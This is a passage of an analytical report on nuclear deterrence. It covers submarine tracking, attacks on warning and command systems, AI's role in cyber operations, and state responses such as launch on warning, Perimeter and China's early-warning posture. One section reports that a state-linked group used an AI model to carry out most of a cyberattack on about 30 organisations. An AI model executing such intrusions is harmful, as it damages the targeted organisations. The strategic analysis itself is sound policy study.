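Stefanick expects new technology over the next 20 years to help protect missile submarines more than it helps hunters find them. The submarines' owner can install sensors close to home, connect them to shore by cable and use active sonar freely, while the hunter has to stay quiet in distant, defended waters.

A hunter that searches a bastion may also run into the owner's sensors. If both searches are random, the chance that the owner finds the hunter first is

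owner's detection rate / (owner's detection rate + hunter's detection rate)

If the owner's sensors would take 21 days on average to find the hunter, and the hunter would take 63 days to find a missile submarine, the owner has a 75 per cent chance of finding the hunter first. If the hunter does start to trail the missile submarine, the submarine can still lead it within range of seabed sensors, even if the submarine's crew doesn't know they are being followed.

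Decoys and mines make hunting submarines riskier. Russia has designed an uncrewed vehicle called Surrogat, with an advertised range of 1,400 km, that can imitate a submarine. Generative AI could make decoys more convincing, although Stefanick thinks a looped recording of a real submarine might be good enough.

Uncrewed vehicles might make trailing cheap. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI might eventually coordinate swarms of them to find and follow missile submarines. But they would struggle to keep up. Stefanick cites a Chinese study in which a large underwater vehicle with an improved power source could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h before running out of energy, which would take about 12 days. At 19 km/h, it could travel only 560 km, in about 30 hours.

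Vehicles could hand over the trail in relays, but the next vehicle would have to be close enough to receive the first one's signal. If they can communicate over 10 km, covering 10 million km² takes about 100,000 vehicles. Greater endurance would not reduce that number, and a louder signal would carry farther but be easier for the submarine to detect. The vehicles also make noise. In shallow-water experiments, Kita (2022), in *Advances in Passive Acoustic Detection, Localization, and Tracking*, used a fixed array to track a vehicle by its motor noise while boats passed nearby.

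Several governments are nevertheless investing in the search. Fetter and Sankaran mention SHARK, an American project for underwater vehicles that would help track submarines, and Manta Ray, a long-range vehicle that might one day do the same. Australia, Britain and the United States are looking at AI and quantum sensing to find Chinese submarines, according to Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea*. In August 2025 Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks in real time during anti-submarine drills near Vladivostok. Defense One's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes the drills as an early demonstration of a five-layer tracking network that China plans to extend across several seas and oceans.

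National Security Journal also reports a Chinese claim that an AI-directed search could reduce a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent. This figure is hard to compare with Stefanick's without knowing the size of the search area and how recently the submarine had been detected.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, argues that a state with a large enough lead in AI could defeat each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent another. It estimates that a breakthrough would come two to five years after the state gained that lead. Software might improve that quickly, but the attacker would also have to build and test sensors across an ocean. Stefanick expects a rival to notice such a system in time to prepare jamming and decoys.

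### Open oceans and narrow exits

American submarines patrol an area about ten times as large as the Russian or Chinese bastions. Stefanick estimates that a search would take roughly ten times as long, so the 180 days in the earlier example would become almost five years. Stefanick considers American submarines at sea essentially invulnerable, now and for at least 20 years.

Chinese submarines have to pass through narrow exits to reach the open Pacific. One is the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 km wide. A Chinese naval study estimated that a large American seabed array there could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 km, depending on the sea conditions and the type of signal. At 63 km, two arrays could cover the strait, but at 5 km it would take 25. The detection range for a fast submarine was 50 to 90 km, so a captain could improve the odds of passing undetected by slowing down.

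Submarines can avoid the straits if their missiles can reach their targets from home waters, but hunters then have a smaller area to search. Keeping submarines in such a bastion also entangles conventional and nuclear forces, because they share the same waters. An American submarine looking for Chinese attack submarines might find a missile submarine instead, or appear to be hunting one. China could therefore come to doubt its deterrent during a conventional war even if the United States did not intend to threaten it.

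The number of submarines at sea also matters. In the two-state model, cautious planners wanted a 90 per cent chance of keeping at least 20 warheads. If each submarine carries 20, only one needs to survive for them to keep that many.

| Submarines at sea | Highest acceptable chance of losing each one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 79% |

A country with one submarine on patrol, as Britain may have, depends heavily on that submarine staying hidden. Larger fleets have more margin, but only if the risks to each submarine are independent. A noise fault shared by a whole class, or a broken code, could expose every submarine at once. Sanchez limits the reassuring conclusion to fleets that are survivable now, so it may not apply to a country such as North Korea, which was developing a diesel-powered missile submarine according to the *Non-acoustic Sub Detection Primer* (2019).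 Diesel submarines are easier to find because they regularly have to come near the surface for air to run their engines.

### How doubt at sea shortens decisions on land

A government that loses trust in its submarines may rely more on its silo-based missiles and prepare to launch them on warning of an attack. For example, a state might have five submarines at sea and more missiles in silos. Its planners think a rival has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, and so a 3 per cent chance of destroying all five. When they learn of a new tracking program, they raise the first estimate to 70 per cent, which raises the second to 17 per cent, above the 10 per cent they can accept. If they respond by preparing the silo missiles for launch on warning, the leader's decision time falls from hours to minutes, even though no submarine has been lost and the program may not work.

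Sending more submarines to sea would help if the rival could follow only a few, but much less if it had found a way to detect the whole class. Building quieter submarines takes years, while a government with suitable missiles and warning sensors can raise their alert level quickly.

Losses at sea are also hard to interpret. Warning satellites detect missile launches but not torpedoes, and a submarine that normally stays silent could be missing for some time before anyone notices. In a conventional war, leaders might have to guess whether a submarine that failed to report had a broken radio or had been sunk. If they assumed two of the five were gone, the acceptable chance of losing each remaining one would fall from 63 to 46 per cent.

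There is little historical evidence that tracking submarines has pushed a state towards faster launch. Long and Green note that Soviet forces, which had needed several hours to launch, became able in the 1960s to launch within minutes in a crisis. But the United States was most successful at trailing Soviet submarines in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and the Soviet Union was improving its land-based missiles anyway.

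States also have alternatives to raising their alert level. An opinion article from Armed Forces Press (2025) recommends that the United States respond to any breakthrough in submarine detection with mobile land-based missiles and homeland missile defence. Mobile missiles could preserve the option to wait. Missile defence might help protect American forces, but it would give Russia and China another reason to doubt that their retaliation would succeed.

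## Attacking or blinding command systems

A submarine that no hunter has found still cannot retaliate if nobody sends it a valid order. A state could therefore lose its second-strike capability without losing any missiles:

chance of retaliation = chance that enough missiles survive × chance that someone with authority survives × chance that the order gets through

Suppose A's planners are 99 per cent sure that their missiles would survive an attack, but only 94 per cent sure that their leaders would and 94 per cent sure that their radio links would. If these risks are independent, the chance of retaliation is 87 per cent. The cautious planners in the two-state model required 90 per cent. Adding submarines would not be enough to reach that level, since even invulnerable missiles would raise the chance only to 88 per cent.

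### Leaders, links and sensors

| Danger | What the state loses | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders killed or cut off | Anyone able to give a valid order | When the first weapon aimed at the leaders arrives |
| Communications broken | A way to reach the forces | When the last dependable link fails |
| Warning sensors blinded or distrusted | The ability to launch on warning | When the sensors fail; if they already have, warning starts later |

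Decapitation is analysts' term for an attack meant to kill a state's leaders or cut them off from their forces. In the two-state model, A's leader had 15 minutes to decide because B's missiles took 30 minutes to arrive. Suppose B also has a submarine near the coast that could hit A's capital in 12 minutes. If assessment takes eight minutes and sending the order takes one, the leader has three minutes to decide. The missile crews can finish their work after the capital is hit.

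Moving the leader to safety uses up minutes available for a decision. Hays recounts that President Carter had his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, hold unannounced evacuations of the White House, which exposed weaknesses in the procedure. A government has less reason to hurry if a successor can be reached. Some states might also authorize commanders in advance to launch.

Broken communications threaten a state that plans to ride out an attack. Suppose A has three independent radio links, each with a 35 per cent chance of failing within the six hours its leader expects to have. The chance of losing all three is 4 per cent. With only two links it would be 12 per cent, above the planners' 10 per cent limit, so they would urge the leader to decide sooner. The physicist James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, writes that cost-cutting since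 the Cold War has left the American system with fewer back-ups. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), he also warns that long-range hypersonic interceptors could one day threaten airborne command posts, now the least vulnerable means of communication.

Blinding sensors does the most harm to a state that relies on launch on warning. In Blair's timeline, satellites detect a Russian attack at minute 1 and the president must decide by minute 17. Without satellites, the first evidence would come from radar, no earlier than minute 10. Assessing it, reaching the president and giving the briefing would take another nine minutes under the normal procedure, so the briefing would end two minutes after the deadline. If the radars failed instead, the satellite warning would come on time but nothing would confirm it.

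A state that expects to lose its sensors may prepare to fire while they still work. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, suggest that Russia might do this if the United States attacked its warning satellites. Russia could begin the launch sequence for its land-based missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice if its radars then detected an attack or were destroyed.

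### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

An attacker could cause all this damage without intending a nuclear war. Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, communications, bases or missiles between nuclear and conventional missions. A Carnegie Endowment (2019) interview with Acton credits the earlier scholar Steinbruner with pointing out that a war in Central Europe could put Russian early-warning radars in the path of conventional weapons. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) extended the argument to equipment in space or far from the fighting, which conventional weapons can increasingly reach.

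American early-warning satellites can detect conventional missiles and alert missile defences. China might attack the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through. Russian warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack them to protect its own satellites. Acton calls these "incidental attacks", because the damage to nuclear command is a side effect.

The victim may not see it that way. Acton and his co-authors describe three ways in which an incidental attack could lead to escalation:

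- *Crisis instability*: Russia or China concludes that its nuclear forces are in danger and disperses them, issues threats or, in an extreme case, uses nuclear weapons first.
- *Misinterpreted warning*: the United States takes a conventional attack on its satellites or radars for preparation for a nuclear one.
- *The damage-limitation window*: the United States does not expect an imminent nuclear attack, but fears losing the sensors it would need to find and destroy enemy missiles if one came later.

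In the last case, a network that used AI to track mobile launchers would be valuable only while its satellites and data links worked, so its owner might feel pressure to act before an enemy could disable it.

How alarming an attack looks depends on what else could explain it. Suppose Russian leaders think there is a 2 per cent chance that the United States is preparing a nuclear strike, and a 90 per cent chance that such a strike would begin by blinding a particular radar. If they see almost no conventional reason to hit the radar, they might put the chance of it being attacked in a purely conventional war at 1 per cent. An attack on the radar would then raise their estimate of a coming nuclear strike from 2 to 65 per cent, above the 60 per cent threshold for striking first in the earlier example. If they recognise that the radar also helps Russia target American satellites, they might put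 the chance of a conventional attack on it at 30 per cent, and their estimate of a coming nuclear strike would rise only to 6 per cent.

Entanglement therefore makes attacks on warning sensors more likely, but less alarming to a victim who understands the conventional motive. Chinese and Russian leaders may not recognize that motive. According to Acton and colleagues, few people in either country regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk, which makes their leaders more likely to assume the worst about an ambiguous event. If China adopted launch on warning, American attacks on its warning sensors could make its leaders fear losing their missiles unless they fired them.

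The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* disputes how dangerous this is. States have attacked systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war. Leaders may even leave such systems alone because attacking them is too risky, an effect called "deterrence through entanglement". Acton and his co-authors think China might resist separating its nuclear and conventional forces for fear of making the conventional ones easier to attack, which suggests that China may value this effect.

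### Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers

In late May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked early-warning radar sites at Armavir, east of Crimea, and at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir but none to the radar at Orsk, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024). In August 2026 outside analysts still did not know whether the Armavir radars were working again.

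Ukrainian sources said the radars monitored their forces. But Acton's calculations suggested that Armavir could detect missiles over only a narrow part of southern Ukraine, including Crimea, while Orsk faced the wrong way and was about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. By the reasoning above, the loss of radars with so little conventional value should alarm their owner most. The United States told Ukraine it was concerned.

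Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. The risk was that Moscow would think Washington had ordered the attack. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, Acton (2024) was certain that Washington had not, but thought senior Russian officials would at least ask whether it had. He judged that back-ups had probably limited the damage to Russia's warning system, and worried more that Russia would expect further attacks.

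A year later, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked the bombers themselves with 117 small drones launched from lorries parked near Russian air bases. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that the drones found and struck some targets on their own, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* says analysts at Jane's, a defence publisher, confirmed that at least 22 were destroyed or heavily damaged. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* cites Ukrainian assessments that some of the aircraft served nuclear command and control.

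| Attack | Target | Russian response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Early-warning radars | Warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of failing to prevent the attacks |
| June 2025 | Bomber bases | Fired 44 missiles and 407 drones at Ukraine five days later |
| December 2025 (alleged) | President Putin's residence | Fired a nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile at an aircraft repair plant in Lviv |

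Litnarovych's *Russian Tu-95s and Tu-160s Fly Heaviest Raid in Months* gives the figures for the June reprisal, which Russia carried out partly with surviving bombers. The Insider notes that no objective evidence supported Russia's claim of an attack on Putin's residence. The alleged attack shows that a government can treat a threat to its leader as a reason to escalate even when the evidence is poor.

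Russian nuclear doctrine would have allowed a stronger response. Its grounds for using nuclear weapons include attacks that disrupt the ability of nuclear forces to respond. USCC's *The Kremlin’s Nuclear Rhetoric Failed* notes that an update seven months before the bomber strikes added a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border to those grounds. Yet CSIS found no public sign in the days after the strikes that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

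Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, attributes Russia's restraint partly to the bombers' role. Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, and they made up only 12–13 per cent of its nuclear delivery vehicles. The losses left Russia well able to retaliate against the United States, the main focus of its doctrine. CSIS adds that Russia has tended to react more forcefully when it sees Western involvement in an attack.

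The case weakens the claim that any attack on nuclear equipment is likely to bring a nuclear response. It is also evidence against deterrence through entanglement, at least when the attacker is a country already fighting for its survival. But it provides little evidence of how Russia would respond if the United States destroyed the same radars and bombers, because American nuclear missiles could follow. Outsiders also might not know if Russia had raised its alert level.

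Russia also has less spare warning equipment than its number of radars suggests. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, estimated in December 2025 that only one of its six Tundra warning satellites was working. The system needs at least four, according to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025). Podvig wrote soon afterwards that the satellites "may not be dead yet". If they are failing, Russia depends more on each remaining radar.

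Starchak expects that, over a longer period, Russia might make up for lost bombers by strengthening its missile or submarine forces, without inspections to reassure the United States. This would be hard to do quickly. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) finds that upgrades to both bombers and long-range land-based missiles are well behind schedule.

The bomber strikes also show that command systems can be much easier to attack than mobile missiles. A large radar stays in one place and appears on commercial satellite images, so an attacker can skip most of the search. The attacker may only need AI that recognises the target in the last few hundred metres of flight, which cheap drones can carry.

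### AI in cyber attack and defence

A cyber operation could damage a command system without any visible weapon. The public evidence on what AI adds to such operations comes from civilian networks and software. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI had carried out most of the operation. The group got into only a few. AI can also help defenders. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them. AI models have improved considerably since then.

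How far this carries over to nuclear command is uncertain. SIPRI describes a hypothetical case in which a state uses AI for a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both nuclear and conventional weapons, and the victim responds as if its deterrent were under attack. Governments would have good reason to keep a real attack of this kind secret.

Command systems also differ from ordinary networks, and from each other.

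| Condition of the system | What helps the defender | What hurts the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Little software and few connections to attack | AI tools have little code to examine, and replacing parts is hard |
| Isolated | No direct route from the internet | Suppliers and incoming data still connect it to the outside, and repairs arrive slowly |
| Being modernised | Engineers can search new code before it enters service | More software and more connections to protect |

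The United States is replacing analogue equipment with digital systems. Hays expects the new systems to be faster and more resilient but also to have new weaknesses, particularly in cyberspace and radio communications. Several organisations are each responsible for part of the work, which could slow repairs that involve more than one of them.

The American system has about 250 parts, so small risks add up. If each part had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use, the chance that at least one part had such a flaw would be 22 per cent. If AI let defenders remove nine-tenths of those flaws first, the chance would drop to 2.5 per cent. Most such flaws would not enable an attacker to stop a launch order, much less send a false one, but a leader might not know whether an attacker had found one that would.

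The defender also has to repair a flaw before the attacker uses it. Suppose AI lets both sides find a new flaw within a day. A company that can test and distribute a repair in a week is exposed for about a week, but a nuclear command centre that must test for six months before changing any software is exposed for six months. The best time for defenders to use AI is therefore before a new system enters service, which makes the present modernisation an opportunity as well as a risk.

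Adding AI to the command system gives attackers another target. SIPRI warns that an opponent could corrupt a military AI system so that it misjudges threats, extract sensitive data from it or disable it at a critical moment. Stolen data might reveal the location of important facilities or people, which would bring back the danger of decapitation. Congress addressed part of this risk in a 2025 defence law. Hays notes that, under the law, AI should not compromise the checking of messages from commanders.

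### A fault or an attack

Cyber operations are also harder to interpret than a strike on a radar. Acton and colleagues point out that a state that finds foreign code in its command system might mistake a spying tool for a weapon. In a crisis, each side would have more reason to spy on these systems, to learn whether the other was preparing to launch. If AI makes intrusions easier, officers will have more of them to interpret.

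A leader can lose time even if nobody has broken into the command system. On Blair's schedule, the president has seven minutes. Suppose a screen goes blank during the briefing, shortly after reports that a rival has powerful new cyber tools. The president spends three minutes asking whether the remaining screens are reliable. The officers want another three minutes in reserve, in case the launch order fails and they must resend it by another route. That leaves one minute for the decision. The six minutes lost are more than twice the two and a half that AI might save in the warning centre.

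Technicians may not settle the question in time. After the false alarm of June 1980, they needed days to find the faulty chip. Investigating a possible cyberattack could take much longer, because finding no intruder does not prove there was none.

Doubt can make a leader less likely to launch as well as more likely. Petrov's distrust of a new warning system helped him to dismiss a false alarm. A president who doubted the sensors but trusted the submarines and the links to them could wait for better evidence. Doubt about the warning is dangerous when the leader also doubts that an order would still get through later.

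### Repair and safety in numbers

AI could reduce both kinds of doubt if it favours defenders. In 2019, Acton thought the balance in cyberspace might shift towards defence, though he expected new technology on the whole to increase the risk of escalation. The DARPA results give some support to the more hopeful view. Defenders have the original code and can test it for years, while an attacker may have to work without access to it.

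As with false alarms, however, making faults rarer makes each one harder to dismiss. Suppose a link fails through ordinary faults once a month, and the leader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an enemy will cut it this month. If the link fails, there is about a 5 per cent chance that an enemy is responsible. If AI-assisted maintenance reduced ordinary faults to one every ten months, that chance would rise to about 33 per cent. The leader is still better off with fewer failures, but would need a quick way to check the cause of each one.

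Large satellite constellations are harder to disable than small ones. Losing three of Russia's six Tundra satellites would take the system below its minimum of four. A constellation of 300 satellites that needed 200 could lose 100 and keep working. An attacker whose weapons succeeded half the time would need about six shots to disable the small system and about 200 to disable the large one.

But if the satellites all ran the same software or depended on the same few ground stations, one cyberattack could disable many of them. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could also damage many at once. Hays lists a possible Russian deployment of nuclear weapons there among the threats to American command systems.

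Large constellations would probably carry much conventional military traffic as well, which would make incidental attacks on them more likely. But each attack would do less harm. A state that lost five of 300 satellites would have little reason to think it was about to lose its warning of a nuclear strike.

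## How a threatened state responds

Spare satellites protect a state only against losing its sensors. A government that also fears for its missiles or its leaders can respond in other ways, which have very different effects on decision time. Suppose A is the threatened state in the two-state model. Its leader used to have six hours to decide after an attack, but its planners now think B could destroy so many of A's warheads that A cannot wait.

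### Seven possible responses

Launch on warning is the quickest response for a state that already has silos and warning sensors. It would leave A's leader with 15 to 19 minutes. B's leader loses no minutes directly, because A's missiles take as long to arrive as before, but B now faces the risk that a false alarm will lead A to launch by mistake. At the earlier example's rate of 0.002 mistaken launches a year, B can expect one about every 500 years.

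Dispersing launchers gives both sides less time to decide at first and more time later. Suppose A hides 100 launchers at a steady rate over three hours. B could still hit 67 of them after one hour and 33 after two, so if B's leader was considering a disarming strike, he or she could not put off the decision. Once all the launchers are hidden, A can wait for days and B gains nothing by hurrying. The time pressure returns when the crews need rest and the vehicles need repairs.

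Pre-delegation helps most against decapitation. In the earlier example of a submarine off A's coast, A's leader had three minutes to act before a warhead reached the capital. If a general in a distant bunker could order retaliation, the leader could wait to see whether the warning was real. B would also have less to gain from killing A's leader, provided B knew about the arrangement. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. But pre-delegation also increases the number of people who can start a war. If ten commanders each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching wrongly in a crisis, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 1 per cent.

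How automatic retaliation affects decision time depends on its trigger. A system that reacts only to nuclear explosions on A's soil lets A's leader wait out a doubtful alarm, because retaliation would still follow if the alarm proved real. A system that fires when sensors indicate incoming missiles leaves the leader no time to decide. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs an automated system because new weapons leave a president too little time. Schwartz and Horowitz find that nearly all scholars, including those fairly optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing humans from the decision.

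A can also build more warheads and launchers, so that it could continue to plan on riding out an attack and still have enough left to retaliate. The effect on B depends on what A builds. Mobile missiles with one warhead each would not greatly endanger B's silos. Accurate missiles with several warheads might, and B could then adopt launch on warning itself.

Moving missiles closer to B saves none of A's warheads, so it doesn't lengthen A's own decision time. In the earlier example, missiles that arrived in 15 minutes instead of 30 cut the other side's decision time from 19 minutes to four. A may still want missiles near B, either to threaten B's leaders as B threatens A's or to reassure allies. If B then moves its missiles closer too, A also loses 15 minutes of decision time.

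Missile defence gives A's leader a reason to wait if an attack is small. A president who sees one incoming missile and expects to shoot it down can wait for radar to confirm whether it is real. But the same defence means that more of B's warheads have to survive a first strike for B to be able to retaliate.

| Response | A's decision time | Effect on B | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Falls from hours to minutes | No minutes lost at first, but a risk from A's false alarms | Days to months if sensors and missiles are ready |
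| Dispersal in a crisis | An early choice, then days | A few hours of pressure to strike, then none | Hours |
| Pre-delegation | Rises if A mainly fears decapitation | Less reason to attack leaders, more risk of an unauthorised launch | Days |
| Automatic retaliation after explosions | Rises | Less reason to attack leaders, some risk of malfunction | Years |
| Automatic launch on warning | Falls to zero | A risk from false alarms that nobody can stop | Years |
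| More warheads and launchers | Stays at hours | Little change, unless the new missiles threaten B's silos | Years |
| Closer or faster missiles | No change until B copies them | Falls by minutes, perhaps to almost nothing | Months to years |
| Missile defence | Rises against a small attack | May fall from hours to minutes if B doubts its retaliation would get through | Years |

A government that suddenly becomes frightened can choose only the responses that are quick to carry out. Building more launchers would preserve its option to wait before launching, but the government has to start years before it needs them.

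### Pershing II, Perimeter and RYaN

The best-known case of states stationing missiles closer to an adversary began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. In December 1979, NATO decided to station 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and 464 slower cruise missiles across several countries, while offering to negotiate.

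A Pershing II could reach the western Soviet Union in ten minutes or less, and radar guidance made it accurate enough to attack command bunkers. Washington gave its range as about 1,800 km, which would have left Moscow out of reach. Soviet officials thought it could fly about 2,500 km and hit the capital. They also had reason to worry about other command posts within range by either figure.

The 108 Pershing II missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so the danger was decapitation. With ten minutes' warning, eight minutes for assessment and one to send the order, a Soviet leader would have had one minute to decide. In February 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its London office that there would be roughly 20 minutes to react to missiles from the United States, but that a Pershing II's flight time would be only four to six minutes. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer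 who was spying for Britain, copied the document.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1972 | The Soviet Union begins testing warning satellites |
| 1974 | The Soviet government orders work on Perimeter |
| 1979 | NATO decides to deploy the Pershing II |
| 1981 | The KGB and Soviet military intelligence begin RYaN |
| 1983 | Petrov's false alarm in September; the first Pershing IIs arrive in November |
| 1985 | Perimeter enters service |
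| 1987 | The INF Treaty bans both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |

The Pershing II cannot have set off all the Soviet responses, because work on launch on warning and Perimeter began years before NATO's decision. American submarines could already strike the western Soviet Union at short notice, and the United States was making its long-range missiles more accurate. The KGB instruction does show that Soviet officials connected the Pershing II with lost reaction time. The missile may have made existing projects more urgent, but that is harder to document.

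Perimeter was designed to let the Soviet Union retaliate after a strike that disabled its leadership. Once someone had activated the system, its radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they detected such signs and the system had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Delegating Destruction*, 2026). It was therefore closer to pre-delegation than to a fully automatic system. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command, later argued that Perimeter gave leaders a reason not to launch on a doubtful warning. It is unknown whether any Soviet leader would have waited because of it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and Blair brought it to wide public attention only in 1993, so it could have done little to discourage an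 American attack before then.

RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet effort to get warning of an attack before any launch. Intelligence officers abroad looked for signs of war preparation, such as lights on late in government offices or unusual blood donor drives. In Moscow, a computer model compared Soviet and American strength. According to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet analysts fed the model selective data that tended to confirm their view of the United States as aggressive. The model's output could therefore reflect the analysts' fears but look like a neutral calculation.

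In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. The advisory board concluded that Soviet leaders may really have feared an attack, and that some Soviet forces raised their readiness. But a US intelligence estimate of May 1984 had found that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and the historian Simon Miles, who used Warsaw Pact archives, argued in 2020 that there was no war scare over the exercise. East German files also show that the KGB was still building up RYaN's staff and its list of warning signs in the mid-1980s, which makes it less likely that the system drove decisions in 1983. The documents are much stronger evidence that the Soviets feared surprise attack in general than that war nearly broke out that week.

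The two governments destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, including the Pershing IIs and SS-20s. Moscow regained the longer warning time but kept launch on warning and Perimeter. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. In August 2025, Russia dropped its voluntary limits on the missiles the treaty had banned.

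### China's early warning counterstrike

China is the clearest current example of a state changing its posture. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and now has about 620. Since 2020 it has also built about 320 missile silos in three desert fields.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) says China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is similar to launch on warning. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the attack later in the missile's flight. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training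 centre, as they would need to in a real counterstrike.

The published times allow a rough estimate of how long Chinese leaders would have to decide. Suppose an alert arrives at minute 4 of a missile's flight, gathering and briefing the leaders takes six minutes, and sending the order and launching takes eight. A missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive from the United States would leave 12 minutes for the decision. If a missile from a submarine took 14 minutes, the leaders would have to decide by minute 6, four minutes before the briefing ended. Gathering and briefing them may also take longer than six minutes, because members of both the Politburo Standing Committee (the Communist Party's top body) and the Central Military Commission have to agree to a launch (Cunningham, 2023, *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*).

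It is less clear that China could launch on warning on an ordinary day. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos with missiles. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that analysts at the Federation of American Scientists had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have other sources. A missile in a silo may also have no warhead. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 Chinese warheads were on missiles in January 2026 and that most of the rest were in storage. China may therefore be preparing to launch on warning in a crisis without keeping its whole force ready in peacetime. It would then first have to take warheads out of storage, and an opponent who saw this might fear an attack.

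The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that China is probably adopting the early warning posture but still appears to hold to no first use. The two are compatible as long as the warning is correct. If China launched on a false alarm, it would be using nuclear weapons first without meaning to.

The larger arsenal has the opposite effect, because it makes waiting safer. Suppose China, like A in the two-state model, needs 40 surviving warheads to get 20 through a missile defence.

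| Warheads | Share that has to survive |
|---|---|
| 290 (2019) | 14% |
| 620 (2026) | 6.5% |
| 1,000 (Pentagon projection for 2030) | 4% |

These figures understate the improvement since 2019, because most of China's warheads were then on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. China is thus acquiring the means both to wait and to launch within minutes, and its leaders' decision time will depend on which option they rely on.

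The silos greatly increase the number of warheads the United States would need for a disarming strike. Destroying 320 silos at two warheads each would take 640 warheads. But American planners must also allow for a Chinese launch before those warheads arrive, and many of China's newer missile types can carry several warheads. If China put enough accurate warheads in the silos to threaten American silos, it would add to the time pressure on a US president.

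### How much of this is fear of AI?

Cunningham wrote in 2023 that outsiders did not know why China was expanding its arsenal so quickly. Zhang, who uses Chinese-language sources, argues that the main motive is concern that Chinese forces would not survive American counterforce attacks and missile defences. In Zhang's account, China's leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011 and set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015–16.

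Tong Zhao, another specialist, puts more weight on politics. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* reports Zhao's view that Chinese leaders believed looking weak was inviting American assertiveness, and wanted to undermine the United States' confidence in its dominance. Zhao also notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy, so even good Chinese sources may not settle the matter.

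Given the timing, AI is unlikely to have been the original cause. In 2015, software for recognising objects in images was improving quickly, but the large fleets of small radar satellites did not yet exist. Fear of better tracking could have strengthened a decision China's leaders had already made for other reasons.

A state's choice of weapons is ambiguous evidence that it fears tracking. It might build silos because it no longer trusts its mobile launchers to stay hidden, and tracking software adds little against a target that cannot move. But it might also build them because it wants many missiles quickly, or wants others to see them. China is probably developing jammers for radar-imaging satellites, which is a better sign of concern about tracking. The Pentagon thinks the jammers would protect targets on the ground, but they would hide ships and air defences as well as nuclear launchers.

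Concern about the survival of its nuclear forces is the best-supported motive for China's nuclear expansion, and AI-aided tracking is at most one part of that concern. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that the expansion came with growing interest in launching under attack. Whatever first caused the concern, China's response matches the model in an important respect, because China has moved towards the minutes-long deadline it once avoided.

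### Russia and North Korea

Russia's option to launch on warning existed long before AI-aided tracking, and its 2020 nuclear policy already listed incoming ballistic missiles as grounds for nuclear use. In November 2024, Russia added a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border. Such a launch is harder to interpret because drones and cruise missiles can change course, and many carry only conventional warheads.

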